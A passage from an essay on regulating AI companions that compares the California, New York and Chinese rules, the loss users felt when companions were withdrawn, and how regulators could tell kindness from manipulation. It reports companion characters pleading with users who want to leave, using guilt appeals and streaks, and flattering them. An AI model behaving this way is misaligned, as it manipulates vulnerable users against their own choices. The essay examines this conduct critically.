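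People who are injured because an operator broke the law can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Thirty successful claims at the $1,000 minimum would equal China's largest fine. Operators must also file annual reports from July 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology laws. The reports will give the number of referrals to crisis services, so they won't show whether users are becoming dependent.

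New York passed its law, S-3008C, before California did. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes its provisions on transparency and safety as similar to California's. New York's three-hour reminder that users aren't talking to a human, unlike California's, also applies to adults. Neither state prevents a character from pleading with someone who wants to leave.

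### Comfort and adult choice

Strict limits could take something valuable from people who have little else. TechRadar's *'Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful'* (2026) takes its title from a therapist's answer to whether other countries should follow China. Vivian, the Grok user who was happier for knowing Valentine, would presumably agree. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found that a warm model had no health benefit on average, but they recruited a cross-section of British adults, and the result could be different for very lonely people.

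Knox and colleagues call a companion harmful if people are worse off than they would be without it, or worse off than with a more responsibly designed one. A lonely man may be better off with Nomi than with nobody, and better off still with a version that doesn't try to keep him from leaving when he says goodnight. His comfort is a strong argument against banning companions, but a much weaker one for keeping streaks and guilt appeals, unless those features are what comfort him.

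Adults might also object that their relationships are none of the government's business. The reported motives behind the Chinese rules give this objection some force. *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites reports that officials worry about falling birth rates and about people who fall in love with chatbots instead of having children. "They want to encourage people to be in actual, real-world relationships," said Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment. Concern about users was probably a motive too, since experts mention suicides by young Americans after conversations with companions. But a rule meant to raise the birth rate doesn't serve the interests of a woman who is content with her AI boyfriend and doesn't want children.

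The Measures ban virtual partners only for minors, but many adults lost their virtual boyfriends anyway when the companies withdrew.

An assistant can also respect people's choices without giving them whatever they want at that moment. Knox and colleagues use the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. A person who asks an assistant to be less affectionate, or who has said goodbye twice, has made a choice too. Adults have more control over the relationship when they can set their own limits and have a way out that works.

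### When a companion disappears

Withdrawing an AI companion can hurt the people a rule is supposed to protect. Li Linlin, a 24-year-old in China, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days after losing him and never got to say goodbye, according to the Associated Press's *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she said.

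Other users lost things they had paid for. Cheng Liang's *Farewell to "Cyber Lovers"?* (2026), in the *Beijing News*, reports that a consumer site had 344 complaints about AI characters by the day the rules took effect. One came from a self-described minor who had bought a custom companion. The app kept forcing changes to the companion's personality and cut back the paid chat features.

This grief is a reason for companies to end services carefully, but it doesn't show that limits are wrong. Companies also withdraw companions for their own reasons, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and users would probably grieve less if the product had done less to deepen their attachment. The Measures require providers to give notice, where they can, before closing a service, but set no minimum notice period. The Measures also give users a right to copy their chat histories. Doubao planned to keep old data available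 in the app for three months, while Qwen told users they would lose access to their past conversations.

A decent shutdown would give users several weeks' notice and a copy of what they wrote. It could also include a last conversation, although nobody has shown that saying goodbye eases the loss.

### Telling kindness from manipulation

A rule against manipulation must account for sentences that can be either kind or manipulative. "I'll miss you" may be pleasant to hear at the end of an evening, but it may also keep someone up until three in the morning. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precise Regulation of AI Humanlike Interaction Services*, find that the core concepts of the Chinese rules need better definitions. They propose a general definition followed by a list of examples, and a test of the risks before a service launches. They would also consider users' mental state when deciding who needs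 special protection, instead of relying so heavily on age.

Lawmakers can avoid part of the difficulty of judging sincerity by regulating specific acts. An inspector can check whether an app closes when the user asks it to, whether a streak resets after a missed day, and whether a character's gratitude appears next to a price. Flattery is harder to check, but an inspector could send an assistant the same budget twice, once with a compliment to the assistant and once without, and see whether its assessment of the budget changes.

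Rules of this kind would not cover an assistant that never pleads, keeps no streaks and gets the budget right, but has the moderate warmth that people in Kirk's trial grew most attached to, and a regulator would struggle to say what it had done wrong.
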